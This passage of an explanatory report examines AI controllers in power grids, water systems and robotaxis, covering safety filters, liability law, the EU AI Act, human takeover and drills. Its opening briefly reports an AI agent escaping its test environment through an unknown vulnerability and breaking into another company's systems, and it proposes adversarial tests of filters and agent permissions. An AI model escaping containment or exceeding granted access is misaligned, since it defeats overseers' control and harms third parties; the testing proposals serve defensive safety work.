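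Permissions are software too, and can have flaws that nobody has found. In July 2026, according to DeBardeleben, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into another company's systems. A safety filter is also software, but it can be a short program that runs on its own processor, takes no text input and does one calculation. As long as an agent has no permission to change the floor, γ or the sensor settings, such a filter gives it much less to exploit, though still more than a mechanical relay would.

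The two kinds of limit work best together. Permissions can keep an agent away from alarms and equipment it has no reason to touch, while a filter or a physical device limits the damage it can do with the equipment it needs.

### Testing the filter without the AI

If a filter works as its designers intend, it will keep the plant within its limits whatever command it receives. The most informative test would therefore replace the AI with a program that deliberately tries to break those limits and can send any command. Testers could run it first in simulation and then at a waterworks that was not supplying anyone, measuring the true water level with their own sensors. A single breach while all the equipment was working would disprove the guarantee.

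If the filter passed, the testers could freeze a sensor, delay a signal or cap a pump's output, and record how far the plant went past its limit and how much warning the operators got. No filter can hold every limit with such faults. A good one would detect that no safe command remained and hand control to the operators while they still had time to act.

A separate trial would have to measure how the filter affects performance. A utility could run the same learned controller with and without its filter on alternate days, keeping the conventional system as a backup, much as Luo and colleagues alternated between controllers. For power grids, researchers would have to start with simulators. *RL2Grid* (2025) already counts load shedding, splitting the grid into islands and overloading lines as violations. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records violations separately from performance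 in five tasks, from running a transmission grid to powering a data centre. Results on shared tasks like these would show whether filters keep working as the grid gets larger and more devices interact.

A utility could test the limits on a language-model agent by giving a team of engineers exactly the tools and permissions it planned to give the agent, and asking them to drain a reservoir. If they succeeded, the utility would know that those permissions were not an enforceable limit.

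## Whether someone can be held responsible

When a controller fails and its limits don't hold, people want to know who should have prevented the failure, who will pay for the damage and who chose to cut off their district. The law handles these questions separately. A utility can have a clear duty to keep the grid running and still owe nothing to a customer who falls on dark stairs. It can also pay every claim without justifying its choice of whom to cut off.

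### Who must keep the grid running

NERC's standards require registered companies to prevent harm and divide that duty among them by role. A transmission operator is responsible for the lines in its area, and a balancing authority matches generation to demand. When a Florida power pool asked which of the two had to correct an imbalance under an earlier standard, NERC answered that the balancing authority must restore real power and the transmission operator must restore reactive power. A company that breaks a standard can be fined more than $1 million a day for each violation.

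The companies also have to use qualified people. Texas RE's *Electric Reliability Acronym Guide* lists standards for personnel performance, training and qualifications. One of them requires companies to staff their real-time control desks with NERC-certified system operators. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual at a control centre who operates the grid or directs its operation. An AI is not an individual and cannot hold the certificate.

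An AI could not lawfully issue an "operating instruction" either. NERC's glossary defines this term as a command by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. A power plant must generally obey such a command from its transmission operator unless doing so is physically impossible, unsafe or illegal. If an AI telephoned the plant and ordered it to reduce output, the plant could ignore the call without breaking this rule. A language model that suggests options to an operator isn't issuing an instruction, because the definition excludes discussion of alternatives.

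These definitions still allow AI to control a grid. The standards let a transmission operator protect its area by acting directly as well as by instructing others, and balancing authorities already send automatic signals to power plants every few seconds. A learned controller could calculate those signals without anyone approving them, and the company would remain responsible for the result.

NERC's rules for remedial action schemes come closest to governing the controller itself. Such schemes are automatic systems that protect a grid by, for example, disconnecting a power plant when a certain line fails. The owner must submit the design for review before switching the scheme on and help analyse each operation or failure afterwards, normally within 120 days. These rules would be a good model for AI, but they define a scheme as one that detects "predetermined" conditions, so they may not cover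 a learned controller that responds to patterns nobody has listed.

### Who pays after an outage

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. To get compensation, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

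Suppose an AI control system misjudges a storm and shuts down a substation. A man who relies on an oxygen machine at home dies, a surge burns out household appliances when the power returns, and a factory loses a day's production. A developer trained the model, an integrator built it into control software, and a utility used that software.

| Company | Position under the directive | Likely defence |
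|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Liable as the maker of a component if the model was defective and made the control system defective | The fault lay in the integrator's design or instructions |
| Integrator | Liable as the manufacturer of the whole control system, even if it bought the faulty model from someone else | The utility changed the system substantially after delivery |
| Utility | Normally only a user of the control system, but liable as a manufacturer if it built the system or substantially modified it | It used the system as the integrator instructed |

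If more than one company is liable, the man's family can claim the full amount from any of them. Households can claim for their appliances. The factory gets nothing under the directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes purely financial losses. The utility can't use it to recover the cost of a damaged transformer either. Both would have to rely on contracts or national law.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect inside a neural network. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A developer can still escape liability in most countries by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence looks weak for failures caused by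 distribution shift, because engineers have known for years that learned controllers can fail in conditions unlike their training data.

The utility might also be liable for the electricity itself, which the directive counts as a product. In a 2022 case against the French distributor Enedis, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a distributor that changes the voltage of electricity for its customers is a producer of it. The ruling interpreted the old directive, but the same reasoning could make a utility pay for appliances damaged by a surge. Product law is harder to apply to a blackout, because the customer has received no electricity that could be defective.

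If the control system was sound and the utility used it carelessly, a claim would depend on each country's negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault involving AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

American customers may have no claim even when a utility is clearly at fault. During the New York blackout of July 1977, a 77-year-old man fell on unlit stairs in his apartment building. A jury in another case had found the electricity company, Consolidated Edison, grossly negligent. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court still held that the company owed him nothing for the fall, because his landlord was the customer for the lighting on those stairs. The judges wanted to keep the company's liability manageable. Customers would still face this problem if an AI controlled the grid.

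### Whether voltage control is a safety component

The EU's AI Act affects compensation as well as prevention. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. The AI Act adds many such rules for high-risk systems, including a requirement that they record events automatically. These records would help investigators after an accident.

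*Being Accountable is Smart* (Volkova, Anapyanova and colleagues, 2024) argues that the Act may leave out some of the most important grid controllers. Infrastructure AI is high-risk only if it is a safety component. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, describes safety components as parts that protect infrastructure or people but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm fits this description because a data centre can run without one, but voltage and frequency control don't, because a grid needs them both to function and to stay safe. A developer could therefore argue that AI used for these tasks isn't high-risk.

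The argument became weaker in July 2026, when the EU amended the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) excludes AI used solely for purposes such as optimising performance, but includes any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety", whatever the developer's purpose. A voltage controller probably qualifies, because its failure can cut off power to people on medical equipment. EU courts also treat recitals as aids to interpretation that cannot override an article.

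The European Commission's guidance has not yet settled the matter. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May before the amendment, state that infrastructure AI is a safety component only if it performs one of six safety functions, such as detecting danger, preventing physical harm or triggering a safe stop. None of the electricity examples mentions voltage or frequency control.

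The European Commission takes a broader view of safety components in the part of its guidelines on ordinary products. Software that makes a household gas appliance more efficient has no safety purpose, but it counts as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, a dosing controller designed to save chemicals would qualify if an underdose could make people ill. The July amendment appears to extend this reasoning to infrastructure.

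Some of the draft's examples are hard to reconcile. It clearly separates AI that adjusts traffic lights, which is high-risk, from AI that only analyses traffic, which isn't. But software that finds anomalies in grid data appears on both lists. It is high-risk if it supports decisions about matters such as grid stability, and not high-risk if it adds to the information an operator considers, although one program could easily do both. The European Commission also excludes a tool that warns of outages, partly because it is "not essential for the safe operation of the system". This is nearly the reverse of the recital's test, in which not being needed for the system to function is a mark of a safety component.

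A good fallback controller could also take an AI out of the high-risk category, because the draft says to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. This makes sense as a judgement about risk, but the utility might then have no duty under the Act to keep records that would explain why the backup was needed or why it failed.

The category has another gap. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, the rules apply only if the national government has designated the utility as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same dosing controller could therefore be high-risk in a city but not in a small town whose utility has not been designated.

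The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining a learned controller would count as a significant change. The compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission should publish its final guidelines by the end of 2026. If they included even one example that named voltage control, much of the doubt would be removed.

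### Choices that always cost someone

A controller can also harm people while working as its designers intended. Owens, founder of the energy analysis platform AIxEnergy, imagines software that restores power after an outage in whatever order maximises economic output, and so reconnects large warehouses before nursing homes. Owens says such choices are already entering grid operations, but gives no example.

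The nursing home's residents would struggle to argue that this software was defective, because it did what the utility bought it to do. They would want to know who gave the warehouse priority, and why. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure. The Act also requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk AI would affect fundamental rights before they use it, but critical infrastructure is exempt from that too.

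Courts may not hold anyone responsible either. ERCOT ordered the load shedding that left millions of Texans without power in February 2021. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, a government body's protection from lawsuits, so customers generally can't sue it for damages.

Grid operators who have only seconds to cut power cannot explain the cut to each district, but they can publish the priority order in advance, name the official who approved it, and record how many hours each district spends without power. Canal managers have days to decide, so they can hear from farmers before moving a gate.

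Mushkani (2025), in *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities*, proposes that residents set such priorities themselves through several months of public discussion, and that software then check an AI's plans against them. If a flood-response agent proposed sending traffic through disadvantaged neighbourhoods, the software would flag the unequal burden and have the plan revised. Because the discussion takes months, it would have to take place long before a flood. Mushkani offers the proposal as an idea to explore and reports no trial.

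### The Brisbane flood in court

Wivenhoe Dam stores drinking water for Brisbane, Australia, and protects the city from floods. Its engineers have to balance these purposes. Releasing water early makes room for more rain, but it may close bridges downstream, cut off rural residents and waste water the city needs in the next drought. If the engineers wait, they may later have to release much more water to protect the dam, when the river is already high.

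In January 2011 heavy rain filled the dam, the engineers made large releases, and the river flooded thousands of homes and businesses in Brisbane and nearby Ipswich. The engineers had a written manual listing which aims took priority at each water level. A public inquiry found that they had worked out after the flood which of the manual's strategies had applied at each stage, but presented these in their report as decisions made at the time. The inquiry referred three of them to the state's anti-corruption body, which cleared them.

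More than 6,000 flood victims joined a class action against the state of Queensland and two state-owned water companies, Seqwater (the dam's owner) and SunWater, because engineers from all three had managed the flood. In November 2019 the New South Wales Supreme Court ruled for the victims. The judge found that the engineers had not followed the manual, had given too little weight to forecast rain and should have released more water earlier. The court later assigned 50 per cent of the liability to Seqwater, 30 per cent to SunWater and 20 per cent to the state.

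Seqwater, which owned the dam, appealed, while SunWater and the state agreed to pay A$440 million to settle their share. In September 2021, more than ten years after the flood, the New South Wales Court of Appeal found that the victims had not proved that Seqwater's engineers breached their duty of care, so Seqwater paid them nothing.

The case had much of what supporters of assigned responsibility ask for, including a written manual, identifiable engineers, public owners able to pay and extensive expert evidence. Two courts still reached opposite conclusions about Seqwater. A rule assigning responsibility for a decision doesn't settle whether the decision was reasonable.

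### What a court would examine if software had set the releases

If an AI had opened the gates, much of the argument would have been about the months before the flood rather than the days of the flood itself. The court would have examined the objective the designers gave the software, such as how many closed bridges it treated as equal to one flooded house, whether that matched the manual, and who approved those weights. It would also have asked whether the software used rainfall forecasts, how engineers had tested it on extreme storms, and whether the staff on duty could have overruled it.

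Mushkani would build on the legal standard of the reasonable person, which the American judge Learned Hand expressed as a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose an early release would cost farmers and rural residents $3 million and reduce the chance of a $1 billion flood in the city by five percentage points. The expected saving is $50 million, far more than the cost, so software that minimised total damage would open the gates. It would do so in every similar storm, and the same farmers would lose each time. The formula compares the totals but doesn't settle whether the city should compensate the farmers.

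Software could improve some of the evidence. The Brisbane inquiry had to establish which strategy tired engineers had been following over a weekend. An AI controller could record every forecast, reading and command as it acted. If the dam's owner kept the exact version of the model, experts could also rerun it to see what it would have done with a better forecast or a different priority for keeping bridges open, which they can't do with an engineer's judgement. But if the owner has retrained the model and discarded the old version, the court may learn less than it would from questioning a person.

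It would also be difficult to compare the defendant's conduct with professional practice. An expert can testify about what competent dam engineers do, but there is little established practice for deploying a learned controller on a dam, and the first operators to do so would have few peers to be compared with.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody deserves the blame for what a learning machine does. People are normally responsible for a machine's actions only if they can predict and control them. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen, so it would be unjust to blame either of them, and the machine itself can't be blamed.

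The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries instead that people will blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the system's human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

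The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car hit in Arizona in March 2018, partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, but also that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had done too little about their tendency to trust the automation. Vasquez was partly to blame, but Uber had designed a job, monitoring an automated car, that people tend to do badly.

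A water operator who has to approve 60 doses an hour would be in a similar position. The operator's name would appear in the log beside the fatal dose, but the name of the manager who set that rate might not. Requiring human approval can therefore make responsibility look clearer while putting it on someone with little control. NERC's fines avoid part of this problem because they fall on the company, although the company can still dismiss the operator.

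Lawyers can answer Matthias that courts can make someone pay without finding them blameworthy. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner's new reservoir had burst into a neighbour's coal mine. Contractors had built the reservoir, and the owner had not been careless, but Britain's House of Lords held him liable because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped. Courts have since narrowed this principle, and Australia's have abandoned it as a separate rule, but legislators could apply it to AI controllers. A utility would then be liable for damage caused by its controller even if nobody could have predicted the failure.

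California has already closed one gap in responsibility. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers issue a notice of the violation to the company.

Deciding in advance who must pay for damage works only if that party has enough money. California makes electricity companies pay for property damage from fires their equipment starts, even when they were not negligent. In January 2019 the state's largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy with an estimated $30 billion in possible wildfire liabilities. A small water company could fail after a much smaller accident, so strict liability for AI would need compulsory insurance or a shared fund. Customers would probably pay for either through their bills.

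DeBardeleben accepts that companies should be liable but thinks this is not enough. A human operator knows that a reckless action could end their career, which may restrain them. An AI has no career to lose, so the threat of liability affects its actions only through the precautions its owner takes beforehand. Without them, liability applies only after the harm. DeBardeleben therefore argues that an action should not be approved and audited only by the process that proposed it. At a water company, this could mean that the vendor whose model sets the doses does not keep the only record of them.

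### A permit that gave California someone to stop

A regulator can also hold a company responsible by withdrawing its permission to operate. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a closed construction area, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

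California could act quickly because Waymo needs the state's permission to carry passengers without a driver. Officials didn't have to prove negligence, find the faulty part of the software or wait for an injury. They also restricted the cars only where the problem had occurred, so Waymo kept running on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Officials didn't need to dispute that figure to justify the ban, which addressed a particular kind of failure.

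A permit also gives a company a reason to be open with its regulator. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The state acted partly because it found that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise had initially failed to show officials the part of the video in which the car dragged her. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business a little over a year later.

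Grid and water regulators have much less to withdraw. NERC registers companies, not their controllers, and California's utility regulator may not know which AI models every utility uses. Montana's Act requires only a written policy. A regulator that licensed each AI controller for particular tasks and conditions could, for example, suspend it from chemical dosing during floods while letting it keep running the filters.

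A city still needs water while engineers investigate, so a licence would also have to require a fallback controller or trained staff. Otherwise the regulator might not dare to suspend the licence. The freeway ban also didn't lead to compensation for anyone or an explanation of why the cars had behaved as they did.

### Rehearsing the inquiry

A utility could test whether responsibility is settled by simulating an outage. It would give two independent teams of lawyers and engineers only the contracts and records it normally keeps. Each team would have a month to name the company that should have prevented the outage, decide who owed money on a dozen invented claims, identify the official who had approved the order of load shedding, and reproduce the controller's commands. If the teams named different companies or could not reproduce the commands, the utility would fail the test and could correct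 its contracts and records before anyone was hurt.

The utility could also ask an insurer to cover damage caused by the controller, with no exclusion for AI. A refusal would be a sign that the utility might not be able to pay for a serious failure, though it wouldn't prove that the controller was dangerous.

Real accidents will provide stronger evidence. The first claims under the revised Product Liability Directive should show whether courts can identify a defect in a learned controller and how they divide the cost between integrators and model developers. After each accident, regulators could also publish what happened to the operator on duty, the managers who deployed the system and the companies that built it. If operators regularly lost their jobs while the same software kept running, Elish's warning would be correct, even if every victim were compensated.

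## Whether people can step in during an emergency

Fines, lawsuits and suspended permits mostly come after a failure. Whether people can intervene during one depends first on how much time they have.

### Seconds on a grid, hours at a reservoir

When a power plant suddenly disconnects, the remaining generators cover the shortfall for a moment with the energy stored in their spinning parts. This slows them down, and the grid's frequency falls. The initial rate of fall, in hertz per second, is

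f₀ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power and E is the energy stored in all the spinning machines. The 2 appears because this energy depends on the square of the machine's speed, so a generator that slows by 1 per cent gives up about 2 per cent of its energy.

If a 50-hertz grid with 120,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy loses a 1,500-megawatt plant, its frequency falls at about 0.31 hertz a second. If nothing responds, the frequency reaches 49 hertz, a common threshold for automatic load shedding, in about 3.2 seconds. If wind and solar plants had replaced half of the spinning machines, the same fall would take 1.6 seconds. To keep the original grid above the threshold, reserves that started immediately and rose at a steady rate would have to replace all 1,500 megawatts within 6.4 seconds.

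Control room operators can deal with a power line that will overheat in 15 minutes, but not with a sudden loss of generation, which they may not even see in time. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes about 140 transmission control centres in the US, which process new data every few seconds and whose operators make decisions minute by minute. Even the last 38 seconds of the Iberian blackout were too short for manual switching.

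Water systems usually allow more time to step in. The time before a tank overflows is its spare volume divided by the difference between inflow and outflow. Suppose a sewage pumping station has room for another 60 cubic metres when its pumps stop. On a dry night, with 40 cubic metres arriving each hour, staff have an hour and a half. In a storm that brings 400 cubic metres an hour, they have nine minutes, so a worker who lives 20 minutes away would arrive too late. A town's reservoir may allow hours and a large dam may allow days. But the weather most likely to cause errors in a learned controller also tends to leave less time to correct them.

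### Why people supervise automation badly

Even when there is enough time, the person on duty may not be ready. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a plant because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. The operator's remaining job is to watch a system that rarely fails and take over when it does, often in the most difficult conditions. Few people can watch a quiet screen attentively for more than about half an hour.

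Bainbridge also observed that automatic control can hide a developing fault. If a water main starts to leak, a controller that speeds up the pumps will keep the pressure normal. The operator sees nothing wrong until the pumps reach their maximum speed, and then has to take over a plant with no spare capacity.

Operators also lose skills they don't use. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Control room work depends heavily on the same kinds of thinking, so an operator may remember how to start a pump but forget how to work out which pump the network needs.

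Some evidence suggests that using AI can erode people's skills quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. CISA warns of the same loss of skill among people who run industrial equipment. It recommends training them to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or what they can see and hear.

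People can also trust a good system too much. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students using a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed more events than students with no aid, because they stopped looking for problems the aid hadn't flagged. Some also followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

Extra alarms don't necessarily help. Industry guidance treats more than about ten alarms in ten minutes as too many for one operator. In the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven oil refinery in Wales, two operators received 275 alarms.

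A monitor that checks the AI can add to the operator's workload. CISA advises operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often real problems occur. Suppose a controller issues a command every five minutes, one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of the dangerous commands but also flags 1 per cent of the safe ones. The operator will get nearly three false alarms a day and a real one about every 35 days. After 100 false alarms in a row, many people would dismiss the next one without checking it.

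People also need time to take over from an automated system. In a driving simulator, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after the automation handed back control. A grid operator has a much more complicated situation to understand. Sharma and Pursiainen add that stress narrows people's attention and reduces their tolerance for complexity, so the operator may find the situation harder to understand in an emergency, when there is more to take in.

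### What control-room experiments have measured

AI can also help operators handle emergencies better. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested 47 people in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Participants dealt with a series of faults, and some had an AI that identified the problem and recommended specific settings. The researchers collected data from questionnaires, eye trackers, smartwatches and records of each action. The group with AI support reported a lower workload and had better awareness of the situation than the group without it.

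Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students with backgrounds like those of new nuclear plant operators had to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. A support system reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25 per cent, and raised their accuracy by 18 per cent.

These results support using AI to advise people in an emergency. They are much weaker evidence that people can take over from an AI that has been in control, because the participants were running the plant themselves and paying attention from the start. Students in an experiment also expect something to go wrong, while an operator on a night shift, after a year without a failure, probably doesn't.

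There is little evidence so far from real control rooms about people taking over from AI. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools for advising operators in a transmission control room. It offers several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and the operators choose one and carry it out. Comparing the plans may help them keep their skills, but they never have to take back control because they have it throughout. The best-documented case of people trying to help AI controllers in a real emergency comes from city streets.

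### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of Waymo's driverless cars operated in the affected area.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company adopted these checks out of caution in its early deployments and that they had worked in smaller outages. During the outage that Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer blocked traffic.

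The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) account to California's utility regulator, the city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and the mayor's texts, as reported in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals went dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrived at the burning substation and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic |
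| About 3 p.m. | Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power. City dispatchers began calling its emergency hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance set out. A disabled Waymo car delayed its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher called the hotline about a car blocking a fire crew, and was still on hold ten minutes later |
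| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo about a car blocking a fire truck |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city received more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

The last two rows show that suspending the service did not clear the streets. Waymo could stop offering rides immediately, but it still had to park or recall hundreds of cars through congested traffic. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to move them in a particular order. A system that handles each car separately is badly suited to planning that order.

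Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96 per cent of them. Some stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, appears to have confused stops with cars when it described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. It also reported at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually.

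The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA thinks the true number of incidents was higher, because its staff were busy with the emergency and didn't record everything.

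Waymo and the city disagree about when the trouble began. The company reported no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters had to move a car as early as 2:20 p.m. That car may have stopped for another reason. Still, the hotline calls from about 3 p.m. suggest there were signs of trouble well before Waymo suspended its service.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". This seems mostly right. Each car did what its designers intended, but the company kept sending cars out under a procedure that could not handle so many cars in an outage this large.

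### When everyone needs help at once

The power cut made the cars need human help and also made that help scarce. In a simple model of how this can happen, a company has 800 cars and enough remote staff to answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car requests help once every 40 minutes, so the staff receive 20 requests a minute and are busy half the time.

In a blackout, each moving car might send the staff a request once every ten minutes. At first the 800 cars produce 80 requests a minute. The staff had seemed twice as large as necessary, but it can answer only 40 a minute, so the queue grows. It stops growing when 400 cars are stationary, because the other 400 produce only 40 requests a minute. Half the fleet is then waiting at any moment, and each request takes ten minutes to reach a person.

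The public figures are not detailed enough to test this model. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide in March 2026. Waymo would not tell the city how many people it had added to handle surges. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, which cars need to contact remote staff, although Waymo attributed the delays to the volume of requests.

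Utilities could face the same problem. A heavy storm might push the river water entering dozens of treatment plants outside the range in their AI's training data. If every controller handed control to an operator, a company that had planned for one or two handovers a week would need experts at dozens of plants within the hour, and the storm might have flooded the roads to some of them.

Hiring more people is one remedy, but most of them would have little to do on a normal day. Waymo instead reduced how often its cars ask for help. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there expect traffic lights to be out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), one of its directors said the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at those lights. The company also added an alert for sudden increases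 in requests.

These changes should shorten the queue by removing some human oversight. Whether this is safe depends on how often remote staff used to tell cars to wait. If they nearly always confirmed what the car already planned to do, little safety is lost, but if they regularly stopped cars from entering dangerous junctions, some of those cars will now enter them.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message. The state can also limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it, which addresses the cause of the queue more directly than the rule on answering calls. A quick answer doesn't guarantee that anyone can move the car.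 The fire department's deputy chief of operations told city officials that remote staff sometimes cannot, and firefighters have to do it.

### Why switching the AI off can be dangerous

An off switch is not always enough. For example, stopping is usually the safest thing a confused driver can do, but a car that stops in front of an ambulance causes a new emergency. The original version of Montana's law would have required utilities to be able to disable their AI, but something would still have to run the equipment afterwards.

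A fallback controller is usually the best replacement, since it can act at once and doesn't get tired. The main danger comes at the moment of transfer. Suppose the AI is running a pump at 80 per cent of its maximum speed, while the idle fallback controller still has 40 per cent stored from the last time it ran the pump. If the fallback takes over at 40 per cent, the flow drops suddenly and a pressure surge may burst a pipe. Engineers avoid this by having the fallback continuously copy the AI's current setting, so that it takes over at the same speed. The fallback also needs its own power and data links, and at least one sensor that doesn't depend on the AI's system.

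Freezing the last setting is simpler and can work for a short time. If the river water is steady, yesterday's chemical dose will probably be safe for another hour. But a frozen traffic signal keeps one street green and the other red indefinitely. On a grid where demand rises by 30 megawatts a minute in the morning, power plants that hold their last output will be 450 megawatts short after 15 minutes. Freezing also preserves the AI's mistake if its last command caused the alarm.

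Manual operation makes the best use of human judgement, but it needs enough staff. K-water's Hwaseong plant has eight automated processes and teams of four. If each process needed an adjustment every 15 minutes, and each adjustment took five minutes of reading instruments and changing settings, the eight processes would take 160 minutes of work every hour, or nearly three people's full time. A team of four could just about manage, with one person left to inspect equipment and answer the phone, but a team of two could not.

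Switching off many controllers at once can be worse than switching off one. If an operator disables AI that is discharging 1,500 megawatts from batteries into the grid, and the batteries stop, the effect is the same as losing the 1,500-megawatt power plant in the earlier example. The grid could reach load shedding in about three seconds. An operator who suspects a flaw in shared software may therefore have to disconnect it in stages, which leaves the flaw active longer at the sites disconnected last. CISA advises utilities to include steps for bypassing or replacing an AI in their emergency plans.

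### What a drill would have to test

Drills should be unannounced. They should simulate a stormy night, when people must still be able to step in, with the link to the AI's vendor also down.

The staff should also not get an alarm telling them the AI has failed. The organisers could have the simulated AI issue slightly wrong commands and measure how long the staff take to notice, find the cause, take control and return the plant to a steady state. The utility would pass only if the total was shorter than the time physically available in the worst conditions it plans for. In the sewage example, the limit would be nine minutes. If the staff needed 12, the utility would have to build a larger tank or install an automatic fallback.

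In some drills, the AI should give a strange command that is correct, because operators who have just practised catching bad commands may start overruling good ones. At Three Mile Island, the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water that an automatic system had started, which helped cause the meltdown.

The drill also has to last long enough to test whether staff can sustain manual operation. Running one control-room post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. After holidays, illness and training, a full-time employee is available for about 33 hours a week, so each post needs about five people. Two posts for manual operation need about ten people with recent practice. The Hwaseong plant, with 25 employees, could probably staff both posts. A small town with three water operators could not, and would have to share staff with its neighbours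 or rely on a fallback controller.

Regular practice is cheap compared with those salaries. If K-water's reported savings of $6.8 million a year build up evenly, running every plant without AI for one day a month would cost the company about $220,000 a year, or 3 per cent of the savings. The bigger drawback is the risk that a tired or unpractised team makes a mistake during the drill, so utilities would be wise to start in a simulator and with the AI ready to resume control.

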